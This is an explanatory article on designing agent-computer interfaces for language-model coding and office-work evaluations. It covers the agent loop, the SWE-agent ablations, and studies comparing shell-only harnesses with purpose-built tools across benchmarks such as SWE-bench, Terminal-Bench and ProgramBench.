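# Designing the interface between language-model agents and computers in evaluation tasks

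## What lies between a language model and a computer

An agent-computer interface is the set of commands that a language-model agent can give a computer, together with the form in which the agent receives the computer's state and the results of those commands. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) introduced the term, drawing on research on user interfaces for people. A language model needs such an interface because it can only produce text and cannot itself open a file, run a program or click a button. Ordinary software has to find a command in the model's text, carry it out and include the result in the model's next input. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in this loop.

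In an evaluation, researchers give an agent a fixed list of tasks and count how many it completes. The count depends on the model and everything around it, so changing the interface alone can raise or lower how many tasks the agent completes. Anyone who builds an evaluation chooses an interface, even if only by accepting a default.

### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each pass starts with a prompt, the full text sent to the model. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, and software turns them back into text. That text is either a final message or a request to use a tool, which is a named operation with a description and typed arguments. If it is a request, the harness (all the software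 around the model) carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One cycle of reasoning, action and result is a turn. Bolin instead uses "turn" for everything from a user's request to the final message, so the meaning of a limit given in turns depends on the source.

Suppose a small Python project has a function, `is_leap`, that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The project is invented, but the messages below follow the format that Bolin prints for Codex. The prompt opens with general instructions and the definitions of the tools. Here there is one tool, which runs commands in a shell, the text command line of an operating system:

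```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string", "description": "The command to execute"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

After the definitions comes the task:

```
Fix this issue in the current project:
is_leap(1900) returns True, but 1900 was not a leap year.
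```

The model has no copy of the project in its prompt, so a sensible first step is to look for the function. It produces this call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": "{\"command\": \"grep -rn -A 1 'def is_leap' .\"}",
  "call_id": "call_1"
}
```

So far the call is only text, and no command has run. The harness parses the text and checks that the call is well formed, that a tool named `shell` exists and that the required argument is there. If the text is malformed, a harness can send back an error message and ask the model to try again, as SWE-agent does. If the call is valid, the harness runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a Docker container or a virtual machine. The sandbox protects the host computer from mistaken commands and lets every attempt at a task start from the same state.

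The command `grep` searches files for a piece of text. Its output goes back to the model as an observation, the text or image that follows an action:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": "./dates.py:14:def is_leap(year):\n./dates.py-15-    return year % 4 == 0\n"
}
```

The harness appends both the call and the observation to the history and sends the whole history to the model again. Codex does this on every pass because each request has to be complete in itself. The model has no access to any part of the history that the prompt leaves out.

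In the second turn the model has the file name and the line number, and it calls the shell with an editing command:

```
sed -i '15s/year % 4 == 0/year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)/' dates.py
```

The observation is empty. Unfortunately `sed` prints nothing when it has replaced the text and also prints nothing when it found no match on the line. SWE-agent fills such gaps with a fixed sentence: "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". That rules out a crash, though not a missed match. A third turn settles the matter by running the function:

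```
python -c "from dates import is_leap; print(is_leap(1900), is_leap(2000), is_leap(2024))"
```

This time the observation is `False True True`. The model then produces a final message with no tool call, such as "Century years now count as leap years only if they are divisible by 400", and the loop ends. The full record of the attempt is called its trajectory.

All of this went through a plain shell, an interface whose only working tool is a command line. SWE-agent added purpose-built tools, commands that its developers wrote for agents. With its file viewer open on `dates.py`, the same repair looks like this:

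```
edit 15:15
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
end_of_edit
```

The observation is then the edited part of the file, with line numbers, so the model receives the new line 15 without a separate command to display it. The tool also runs a syntax check before accepting the change and discards an edit that fails. Only the interface differs from before, since the model, the bug and the correct repair are the same.

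### Model, interface, harness and task

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a model plus a harness, and then split the harness into six parts:

agent = ⟨M, I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩

M is the model. The observation interface, I_obs, determines what the computer returns to the agent, and the action interface, I_act, determines what the agent can do on the computer. Together they form the agent-computer interface. The remaining parts belong to the harness but lie outside this interface. The context manager C selects what goes into each prompt, the control loop L determines when to continue and when to stop, S stores files and other state, and V verifies results and enforces permissions.

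The boundary of the interface is a convention, and sources draw it differently. Yang and colleagues counted the management of old observations as part of the interface. Keeping it separate lets an experimenter change the commands while holding the treatment of the history fixed, and so learn which of the two affected the score. In the leap-year example, replacing `sed` with `edit` changes the interface. Raising the turn limit from 50 to 100 changes the harness, and using a different bug report changes the task.

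Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds another piece of software, the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records the trajectories and grades the results. It can run one agent on many benchmarks or many agents on one benchmark. Anthropic also points out that an evaluation of "an agent" always tests the model and its agent harness together. SWE-bench's main ranking includes many kinds of systems, and its team keeps a separate ranking, Bash Only (bash is a common shell), for comparing language models directly.

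The choices that belong to the interface are these:

- which commands exist, from a plain shell to a full set of purpose-built tools
- the form of a command, such as a structured call, keystrokes in a terminal or a piece of program code
- the names, descriptions and arguments in the tool definitions
- how an edit identifies the text to change, for instance by line number or by quoting the old text
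- how a search reports its matches
- how much of a file or a log comes back at once, and what notice replaces the rest
- the wording of error messages and of empty results
- which mistakes the interface catches before they take effect
- for graphical programs, whether the agent receives a screenshot, a text list of the elements on the screen, or both.

### What the main benchmarks require

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an automatic check, and the success rate is the share of checks that pass. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trajectory from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The benchmarks below grade outcomes, so researchers can run the same tasks through quite different interfaces.

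For SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It succeeds if tests that failed before now pass and the tests that guard existing behaviour still pass. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained, scored in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that each passed a review by three software engineers. OpenAI set up that review in 2024 but has since stopped reporting Verified scores. The reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) are that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have been trained on some of the tasks.

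SWE-bench Pro, by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects, some of them private company code. Its scoring follows the same pattern, but the agent also receives a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the expected classes and functions. OpenAI initially recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If a task's tests reject correct code, agents will fail it with almost any interface, so the task gives no information about which interface is better.

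Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, such as compiling software, configuring systems and training models. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of an instruction, a Docker container, a reference solution and a test suite that checks completion; the score is the share of tasks solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) notes that the benchmark's own agent, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between turns. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired 28 of them for version 2.1. With Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team began adding, fixing and removing tasks continuously, so a reported score should include the version number.

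ProgramBench gives the agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agent has to write code that reproduces the program's behaviour. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) count a task as resolved only if every hidden test of that behaviour passes and they find no cheating; the median task has 770 tests. They ran all models in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in harness design would not affect the comparison.

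Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved from text to the desktop with OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks for a real operating system in a virtual machine, with programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a structured text list of on-screen elements, originally meant for assistive software) or both, and responds with Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard. A separate script for each task then checks the final state, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lists a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, from July 2025 and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026. The successor has 108 much longer tasks, and Epoch AI explains that it grades them on weighted checkpoints, with separate figures for tasks completed in full and for partial progress.

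### Why a good interface for people can be a bad one for a model

A programmer who gets 2,000 lines of output from a test suite skips to the red text at the bottom. A model has to process all 2,000 lines, and *SWE-agent* (Yang et al.) notes that all content uses a fixed amount of memory and computation. Irrelevant text can also draw the model's processing away from the lines that matter.

The cost recurs, because the history goes back to the model on every turn. Suppose the first prompt holds P tokens and each turn adds d more. The nth call then processes P + (n − 1)d tokens, and a run of N calls processes

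NP + dN(N − 1)/2

input tokens in total. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 more per turn and 50 calls, the last prompt is 54,000 tokens long, but the run as a whole has processed 1,475,000. If a careless command in the fifth turn prints 10,000 useless tokens, they come back in each of the 45 later prompts and add another 450,000. Prefix caching, the reuse of computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, makes the repeated part cheaper. The useless text still takes up room.

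A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can process at once, including the text it produces. The two models that Yang and colleagues used in 2024 had windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, which is more than four million tokens even at ten tokens a line. An agent therefore has to work through a project in pieces, and the interface determines how large the pieces are and what the agent learns about the parts it has not opened.

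Programs for people also leave much unexplained. Users have to know that a grey button is unavailable, and which keys exit a full-screen text editor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* that people infer such missing context and recover from ambiguity, while agents need explicit operation names, typed inputs and stated failure modes. Their position paper reports no experiments and probably overstates the contrast for current models, which can often work out an unfamiliar program by trying it. But each attempt uses a turn and adds its output to the history.

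Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models lacked the visual understanding to operate graphical programs directly, but Anthropic now lists agents that work through screenshots and mouse clicks among the common types in use. Yang and colleagues also observed that models could benefit from some features of these programs without visual understanding. A programmer's editor, for example, checks syntax as its user types and jumps straight to a definition, and an interface could deliver both as a few lines of text.

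## The SWE-agent experiments: purpose-built commands against a plain shell

SWE-agent was an early attempt at such an interface, and in 2024 Yang and colleagues used it to measure how much an interface matters. They kept the language model fixed and varied the commands and feedback. They used two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each attempt had a budget of $4, and when it ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made.

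### The commands and their feedback

SWE-agent runs on top of a Linux shell, so the agent can still use `grep`, `python` and other ordinary programs. It adds ten commands: four for viewing files, three for searching, two for creating and editing files, and one for submitting the result. Each turn, the agent writes a short passage of reasoning and then one command. It cannot open interactive programs such as vim.

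The command `open` displays a window of at most 100 numbered lines from a file. It also shows the file's path, its total length and the number of lines above and below the window. The agent moves the window with `scroll_down`, `scroll_up` or `goto`. In a plain shell, `cat` prints the whole file, and an agent that has used `sed` to print lines 1 to 100 has to work out the next range itself instead of just writing `scroll_down`.

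Two of the search commands look for text, `search_file` in one file and `search_dir` in a whole directory, while `find_file` looks for file names. In the leap-year project, a directory search would look like this:

```
search_dir "is_leap"

Found 4 matches for "is_leap" in /project:
/project/dates.py (1 matches)
/project/tests/test_dates.py (3 matches)
End of matches for "is_leap" in /project
```

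A search gives the agent file names and match counts, without the matching lines. If there are more than 50 results, the tool shows none of them and returns a message to narrow the query. That keeps the observation short but requires another call to the model.

The `edit` command replaces a range of lines, using the line numbers that the viewer displays. It then runs a linter, which checks the code without executing it. The linter looks for only a few kinds of error, mainly broken syntax, wrong indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduces one, the command restores the file and returns the error, the edited code and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. The agent might misdiagnose the mistake if it didn't see the error type, and it repeated the same edit more often if it didn't see the edited code. Without the original code, it had to rely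 on text from several turns earlier.

The check also rejects some sensible edits. If an agent removes an argument from a function's first line while the body still uses it, the linter finds an undefined name and the tool rejects the edit. The agent has to change the body first or change everything in one edit, and the function may be longer than the 100 lines in view.

SWE-agent also shortens the history. It replaces all but the five latest observations with a single line each, such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", and keeps the agent's reasoning and commands. This saves tokens and removes outdated copies of files that the agent has since edited. The prompt also includes the full record of a successful attempt at another task, as a demonstration, and tips that the developers wrote after reading failed runs.

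### Four principles

Yang and colleagues arrived at this design by reading trajectories on a separate set of development tasks and changing the interface where the agent struggled. They drew four principles from the work:

1. **Actions should be simple.** Many shell commands have dozens of options. A command with a few options and short documentation is easier to use correctly.
2. **Actions should be compact.** Important operations such as editing should take as few turns as possible. An interface that makes the agent assemble them from many small steps is a poor one.
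3. **Feedback should be informative but concise.** After an edit, for example, the agent should receive the revised lines and little else.
4. **Guardrails should limit the damage from mistakes.** The syntax check is the main example, because it catches an error before later edits build on it.

The principles can conflict. The cap on search results makes feedback more concise, but it can make a second search necessary. The syntax check prevents errors but makes some edits less compact. Yang and colleagues advise weighing how many common errors a guardrail prevents against how much it hampers the model's preferred way of working.

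They chose the remaining settings by trying several combinations on 37 development tasks, with five samples for each combination. The advantage of a 100-line window was much clearer for GPT-4 Turbo than for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 15.1%, with a 100-line window and the shortened history, and doubling the window to 200 lines reduced this to 10.8%. For Claude 3 Opus, the same change reduced the score only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and another combination with a 200-line window tied for its best result.

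### What happened when parts were removed or changed

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. Yang and colleagues ran theirs with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The table adds the number of tasks each percentage represents.

| Version of SWE-agent | Success rate | Tasks solved | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 18.0% | 54 | – |
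| No `edit` command | 10.3% | 31 | −7.7 |
| `edit` without the syntax check | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| Search results one by one | 12.0% | 36 | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 | −5.3 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | 45 | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 | −1.7 |

Removing the `edit` command hurt performance the most. The agent then had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for multi-line changes and prints nothing to confirm them. This version solved 10.3% of tasks, no better than the 11.0% solved by an agent with only a shell and a demonstration. The viewer and search commands thus brought no visible gain on their own. Their value seems to have depended on `edit`, which uses the line numbers shown in the viewer.

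The agent did worse both when the viewer showed only 30 lines, which left out too much of the surrounding code, and when it showed the whole file, which included a lot that had nothing to do with the bug. This result and the loss from keeping the full history both fit the third principle. No row tests the first principle, because none of the versions changes how many options a command has or how long its documentation is.

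The last two rows concern the wider harness, because neither the history nor the demonstration changes what a command does or returns. The smaller differences are the least certain, because scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7% across six repeat runs of the full system.

### The 10.7-point gain

The paper's introduction gives SWE-agent's advantage over a plain shell as 10.7 percentage points. That figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration, at 18.0%, to a shell agent without one, at 7.3%. It therefore combines the effect of the interface with the effect of the demonstration. Yang and colleagues report all four combinations, so it is possible to separate the two:

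| | No demonstration | With demonstration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain shell | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| Difference in points | 9.0 | 7.0 |

When both setups include a demonstration, the gain is 7.0 points, or 21 more tasks out of 300. The paper also reports this as a 64% relative increase, from 11.0% to 18.0%. The two headline figures therefore have different baselines, and combining them would misrepresent both.

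The demonstration added 3.7 points to the shell agent and 1.7 to SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues think it mainly teaches the model the format of commands and may not help with the engineering itself. The demonstration also raised the shell agent's average cost per solved task from $0.79 to $1.46, close to SWE-agent's $1.67. When both agents had the demonstration, the purpose-built commands let SWE-agent solve many more tasks at a slightly higher cost per solved task.

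The paper's comparison with earlier systems is weaker evidence about interfaces, despite the more impressive result. On the full SWE-bench, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of tasks, against 3.8% for the best earlier system. That system retrieved some files and had the model write a fix in one step, without running anything. Much of the improvement could therefore come from letting the model work in a loop, rather than from the design of the interface.

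Even the 7-point figure has limits. Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent's commands and tips around GPT-4 Turbo's failures, but they adapted the shell agent from an earlier framework, InterCode, and describe no similar effort to improve it. They also ran the shell agent only with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of SWE-bench Lite through SWE-agent, so another model could use the interface, but there is no Claude 3 Opus shell result for comparison.

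### Why one-by-one search did worse than no search tool

The one-by-one version copied how people search in a code editor. It displayed a match with some surrounding lines, and the agent moved through the rest with `next` and `prev`. People usually skim a few results and stop, but Yang and colleagues found that when there were many matches, agents tended to call `next` until they had looked at every one. Each call used a turn and added more code to the history, and some attempts ran out of money or context before the agent had fixed anything. An agent without search commands still had `grep`, which can print many irrelevant lines but takes only one turn.

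For example, while working on a bug in the code checker pylint, the agent searched for "notes" with the summarised tool and received 24 matches in 11 files. One file, `misc.py`, had nine of them, so the agent opened it and found the faulty code. Looking through the results one at a time could have taken 24 turns, while the median successful attempt on the full benchmark took 12.

The same trajectory shows a bug in the purpose-built search tool. The agent first searched for `--notes`, the name of the option in the bug report. The tool passed this text to `grep`, which treated it as one of its own options and printed an error. SWE-agent then displayed a message that there were no matches. The agent repeated the same search before trying "notes" without the dashes. Purpose-built commands can hide the complexity of the shell, but they can also introduce new bugs.

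In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the summarised search was no help at first. The agent searched for "Derivative" and was told "More than 182 files matched" and asked to narrow the search. It guessed at file names for several turns before searching for "class Derivative", which led it to the right place. It then scrolled through the class, which is many hundreds of lines long, until the budget ran out. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's poor choice of searches, but the 100-line window also slowed the agent down, since every scroll took another turn.

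### How failed edits led to more failed edits

The syntax check rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of the 2,294 attempts (51.7%) on the full SWE-bench. An agent that started to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit accepted. After one rejection, the chance fell to 57.2%. An edit counted as accepted if it passed the syntax check, whether or not it fixed the bug.

Agents that recovered did so after 2.2 rejected edits on average, while those that gave up and moved to another command had made 5.6. Yang and colleagues also describe how one mistake can lead to the next, because the rejected code stays in the recent history and the agent sometimes writes its next edit as if that code were in the file. This is one reason to include the original lines in the error message.

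The fall from 90.5% to 57.2% does not show that the first rejection caused all the later ones, because difficult edits are more likely both to fail once and to fail again. The ablation is better evidence that errors spread, because it compares the same tasks with and without the check. The success rate was 18.0% with the check and 15.0% without it. Without the check, a misplaced bracket stays in the file, and the agent has to work around it in later edits.

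Even with the check, editing remained a common cause of failure. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 unsuccessful attempts on SWE-bench Lite by cause, after finding that it agreed with their labels on 87% of a sample of 15. It attributed 23.4% to repeated failed edits and 52.0% to fixes that changed a reasonable part of the code but were incorrect or too narrow. Better commands can do little about such fixes, except perhaps make them easier to test.

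More time would probably not have helped much either. Successful attempts cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged $2.52 and 21 turns. After about 20 turns, agents mostly kept making local edits and rarely went back to look for a different approach.

### After SWE-agent

Other developers tried different sets of commands. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes AutoCodeRover, which lets an agent look up classes and methods directly, and RepairAgent, which limits the tools available at each stage of a repair.

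The models in these experiments have since been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the tested version of GPT-4 Turbo among its 2026 shutdowns, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives January 5, 2026 as that model's retirement date. SWE-agent's developers write in their description of mini-SWE-agent that more capable models no longer need much of the special interface. The next section examines whether the advantage over a plain shell has lasted.

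## Choosing between a plain shell and a set of tools

The designer first decides whether to give the agent only a shell or to add purpose-built tools for reading, searching and editing files. Many later choices, such as how to word a tool's description, arise only if there are tools. In a 2024 comparison, agents with these tools scored 7 points higher than agents with only a shell. In experiments from 2026, the better option depended on the model and the kind of task.

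### An agent with nothing but bash

About a year after SWE-agent, some of its developers built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash and whose core is about 100 lines of Python. In describing it, the developers advise against writing a special tool for every job, because newer models need few of them. If a task involves opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into a project), for example, the designer can tell the model to work out how.

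The harness is simpler in two other ways. It starts a new process for every command instead of keeping a shell session open. A `cd` in one turn has no effect in the next, so the model has to write `cd project && pytest` as a single command, but moving the agent into a sandbox only requires changing one function call. The harness also never shortens the history, so the saved trajectory is exactly what the model received, which makes debugging easier.

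A harness this small is attractive for evaluation because it has few features that could suit one model better than another. The developers report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a strong model can do well with just a shell, though tools might still improve its score.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, looked for the missing comparison in the benchmark's public ranking by matching entries that used the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% and SWE-agent scored 9.6 points higher. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent scored 64.9% and SWE-agent's lead shrank to 4.1 points. OpenHands, another agent with a more elaborate harness, led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with the older model and 5.5 with the newer one. These systems differ in more than their tools, so the trend is only suggestive.

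### One harness, with and without tools

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They built a harness whose parts they could swap independently, and ran it with three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per harness setting, with at most 300 steps per task.

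In the tool condition, the agent had bash and separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, listing directories, finding files by name, searching their text and fetching web pages. In the other condition, it had to do all of this through bash. Planning and context management were the same in both.

| Benchmark and model | Tools and shell | Shell only | Change in points | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
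| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0 | $0.09 → $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | $0.34 → $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6 | $2.33 → $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2 | $3.14 → $1.72 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1 | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | $0.28 → $0.41 |
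| Nemotron-3 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | $2.22 → $2.75 |

The smallest Nemotron model needs the tools, the middle one does about as well either way, and the largest does better without them at about half the cost on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral doesn't fit this pattern, since it had the best SWE-bench Verified score of the four models with tools, 2.8 points ahead of the largest Nemotron, but was 24 points behind that model with only a shell. A ranking that uses a plain shell therefore also measures how well each model uses a shell.

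Four of the eight differences are statistically significant: the 30B model's on both benchmarks, and the 550B model's and Mistral's on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral's gain on Terminal-Bench is six tasks out of 89, so it could easily be noise.

### Why the same change helps one model and hurts another

In the shell-only condition, the 30B model often failed before it had done any work. Models see many examples of tool calls during training, and Fan and colleagues found that this one kept calling tools that no longer existed, so the harness had nothing to run. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the shell-only attempts ended after such calls, and the average attempt fell from 71 turns to 15. On SWE-bench Verified, 75.4% of the shell-only attempts ended without an edit to the project's code, compared with 27.8% when the model had the tools.

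The 550B model instead packed more work into each command. In the leap-year example from the first section, a capable model could make the repair, display the result and test it in one turn:

```
sed -i '15s/year % 4 == 0/year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)/' dates.py &&
sed -n '14,15p' dates.py &&
python -c "from dates import is_leap; print(is_leap(1900), is_leap(2000), is_leap(2024))"
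```

With Fan and colleagues' file tools, the same work takes at least three calls, because their harness rejects an edit to a file that the agent has not read in full. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives a larger example, a script that renames a variable across four files. The script first counts how often each piece of code it will replace occurs, and stops before writing anything if a count is wrong. The same command then formats the code, runs several checks and the relevant tests, and prints a summary of the changes.

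With fewer calls, the model also processes the history fewer times. The 50-call run in the first section processed 1,475,000 input tokens. If the agent got the same text in 25 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens, the total would be 725,000. With only a shell, the 550B model made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified. The median size of its largest edit in a task rose from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it re-edited a file fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task.

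Mistral's results suggest that skill with a shell depends on the task. On SWE-bench Verified, 32.8% of its shell-only attempts ended without an edit, against 1.2% with tools. Among its failed attempts, the share that never found the right file rose from 16.0% with tools to 41.4% without them. Mistral's choices in the tool condition were a warning sign. It used bash for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so removing the other tools took away most of its usual actions on SWE-bench Verified and relatively few on Terminal-Bench.

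However, the experiment changed more than the list of commands. In the tool condition, the harness also tracked which files the agent had read, detected outside changes to them and ran an automatic check after each edit to a Python file. It did none of this for edits made through bash. The instructions to the model also differed. Mistral's 23-point loss is therefore the combined effect of all these differences, and some of it may come from the missing checks. SWE-agent lost 3 points in 2024 when its developers removed only the syntax check.

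A shell-only harness can keep some of these protections. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* recommends limiting output length, reporting exit codes and timeouts, and controlling file and network access from outside the model. The post describes equal or better results after a switch to a shell-centred setup, but gives no figures.

Fan and colleagues also tested planning by giving the agent a to-do list, which the harness showed it again before every turn. For the 30B model, the list raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because fewer attempts stopped before the first edit. For the 550B model and Mistral, it cut costs on the same benchmark by about 30% and lowered the success rate by 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively. Both models spent less time rechecking finished work.

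### Repairing a project and writing one from scratch

SWE-bench tasks usually need small changes to a few files. Hu and colleagues tested whether the same conclusions hold for other kinds of programming. They ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose features include file tools and planning. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 70 from ProgramBench and all 54 from GitTaskBench, where the agent has to use an existing code project to complete a practical task.

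On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed as the Qwen models improved, from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek results are less regular. OpenCode barely helped the oldest model, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle ones more, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored 34.3% against mini-SWE-agent's 33.7%, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model may be unable to use a complex harness, while a strong one can solve most of the same issues without it.

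On the other two benchmarks, the stronger models gained the most. On ProgramBench, where the agent has to recreate a whole program, only the latest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Hu and colleagues point to how large and open-ended these tasks are, and say developers may also have trained their models specifically on SWE-bench-style repairs.

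OpenCode differs from mini-SWE-agent in many ways, so Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They tested the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Without additions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.14. These scores seem to be the average percentage of tests passed, a more lenient measure than the percentage of programs that pass every test.

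| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The file tools let the agent read, write and edit files and find them by name. They helped both models, even though bash can do all of this. This may be because a program written from scratch can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a model that creates a long file through the shell has to wrap the text in a command and get the quoting right. A `write_file` tool takes the text as a plain argument. The new tool layer also changed how the agent issues calls, so the four tools may not account for the whole gain.

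A subagent is a separate run of the model that receives part of the task, starts with an empty history and reports back. Subagents for examining the original program, comparing its behaviour with the new version and reviewing the final submission gave the largest gains. General subagents for jobs such as architecture design and test writing lowered the score. Planning, and a library of instructions the agent could load when needed, gave smaller gains.

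Context compression saved large outputs to files, left short previews of them in the prompt, and shortened or summarised long histories. It cut prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent still needed. Without compression, Qwen3.7-Max averaged only about 38,000 prompt tokens per step, far below the 350,000-token budget they set for the history, so much of the damage may have come from the short previews rather than the summaries. The agents also stopped much earlier with compression, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaging 54 steps instead of 142.

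The full combination came within about 2 points of OpenCode and of Anthropic's Claude Code on both models. Hu and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning. They also cut ProgramBench's usual step limit from 1,000 to 300, which may have favoured harnesses that do more in each step.

### Evidence from newer commercial models

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, including its online services and coworkers. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. Both give partial credit. The table shows scores, with the cost per task in brackets.

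| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools without a shell | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Tools called from a program | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |
| Tools and shell | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
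| Shell only | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |

The gap of more than 20 points on TheAgentCompany is between agents with a shell and agents without one. Agents without a shell cannot run arbitrary code, so the gap is weak evidence about whether file tools are useful alongside a shell. Mak and colleagues also had to write the 60 tools for this benchmark themselves, and a better set might have scored higher. The last two rows are closer to Fan and colleagues' experiment. In those rows, adding tools to the shell made no detectable difference to the score, but it more than doubled the number of tokens for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany. Letting agents save their own tools for later tasks did not raise scores either.

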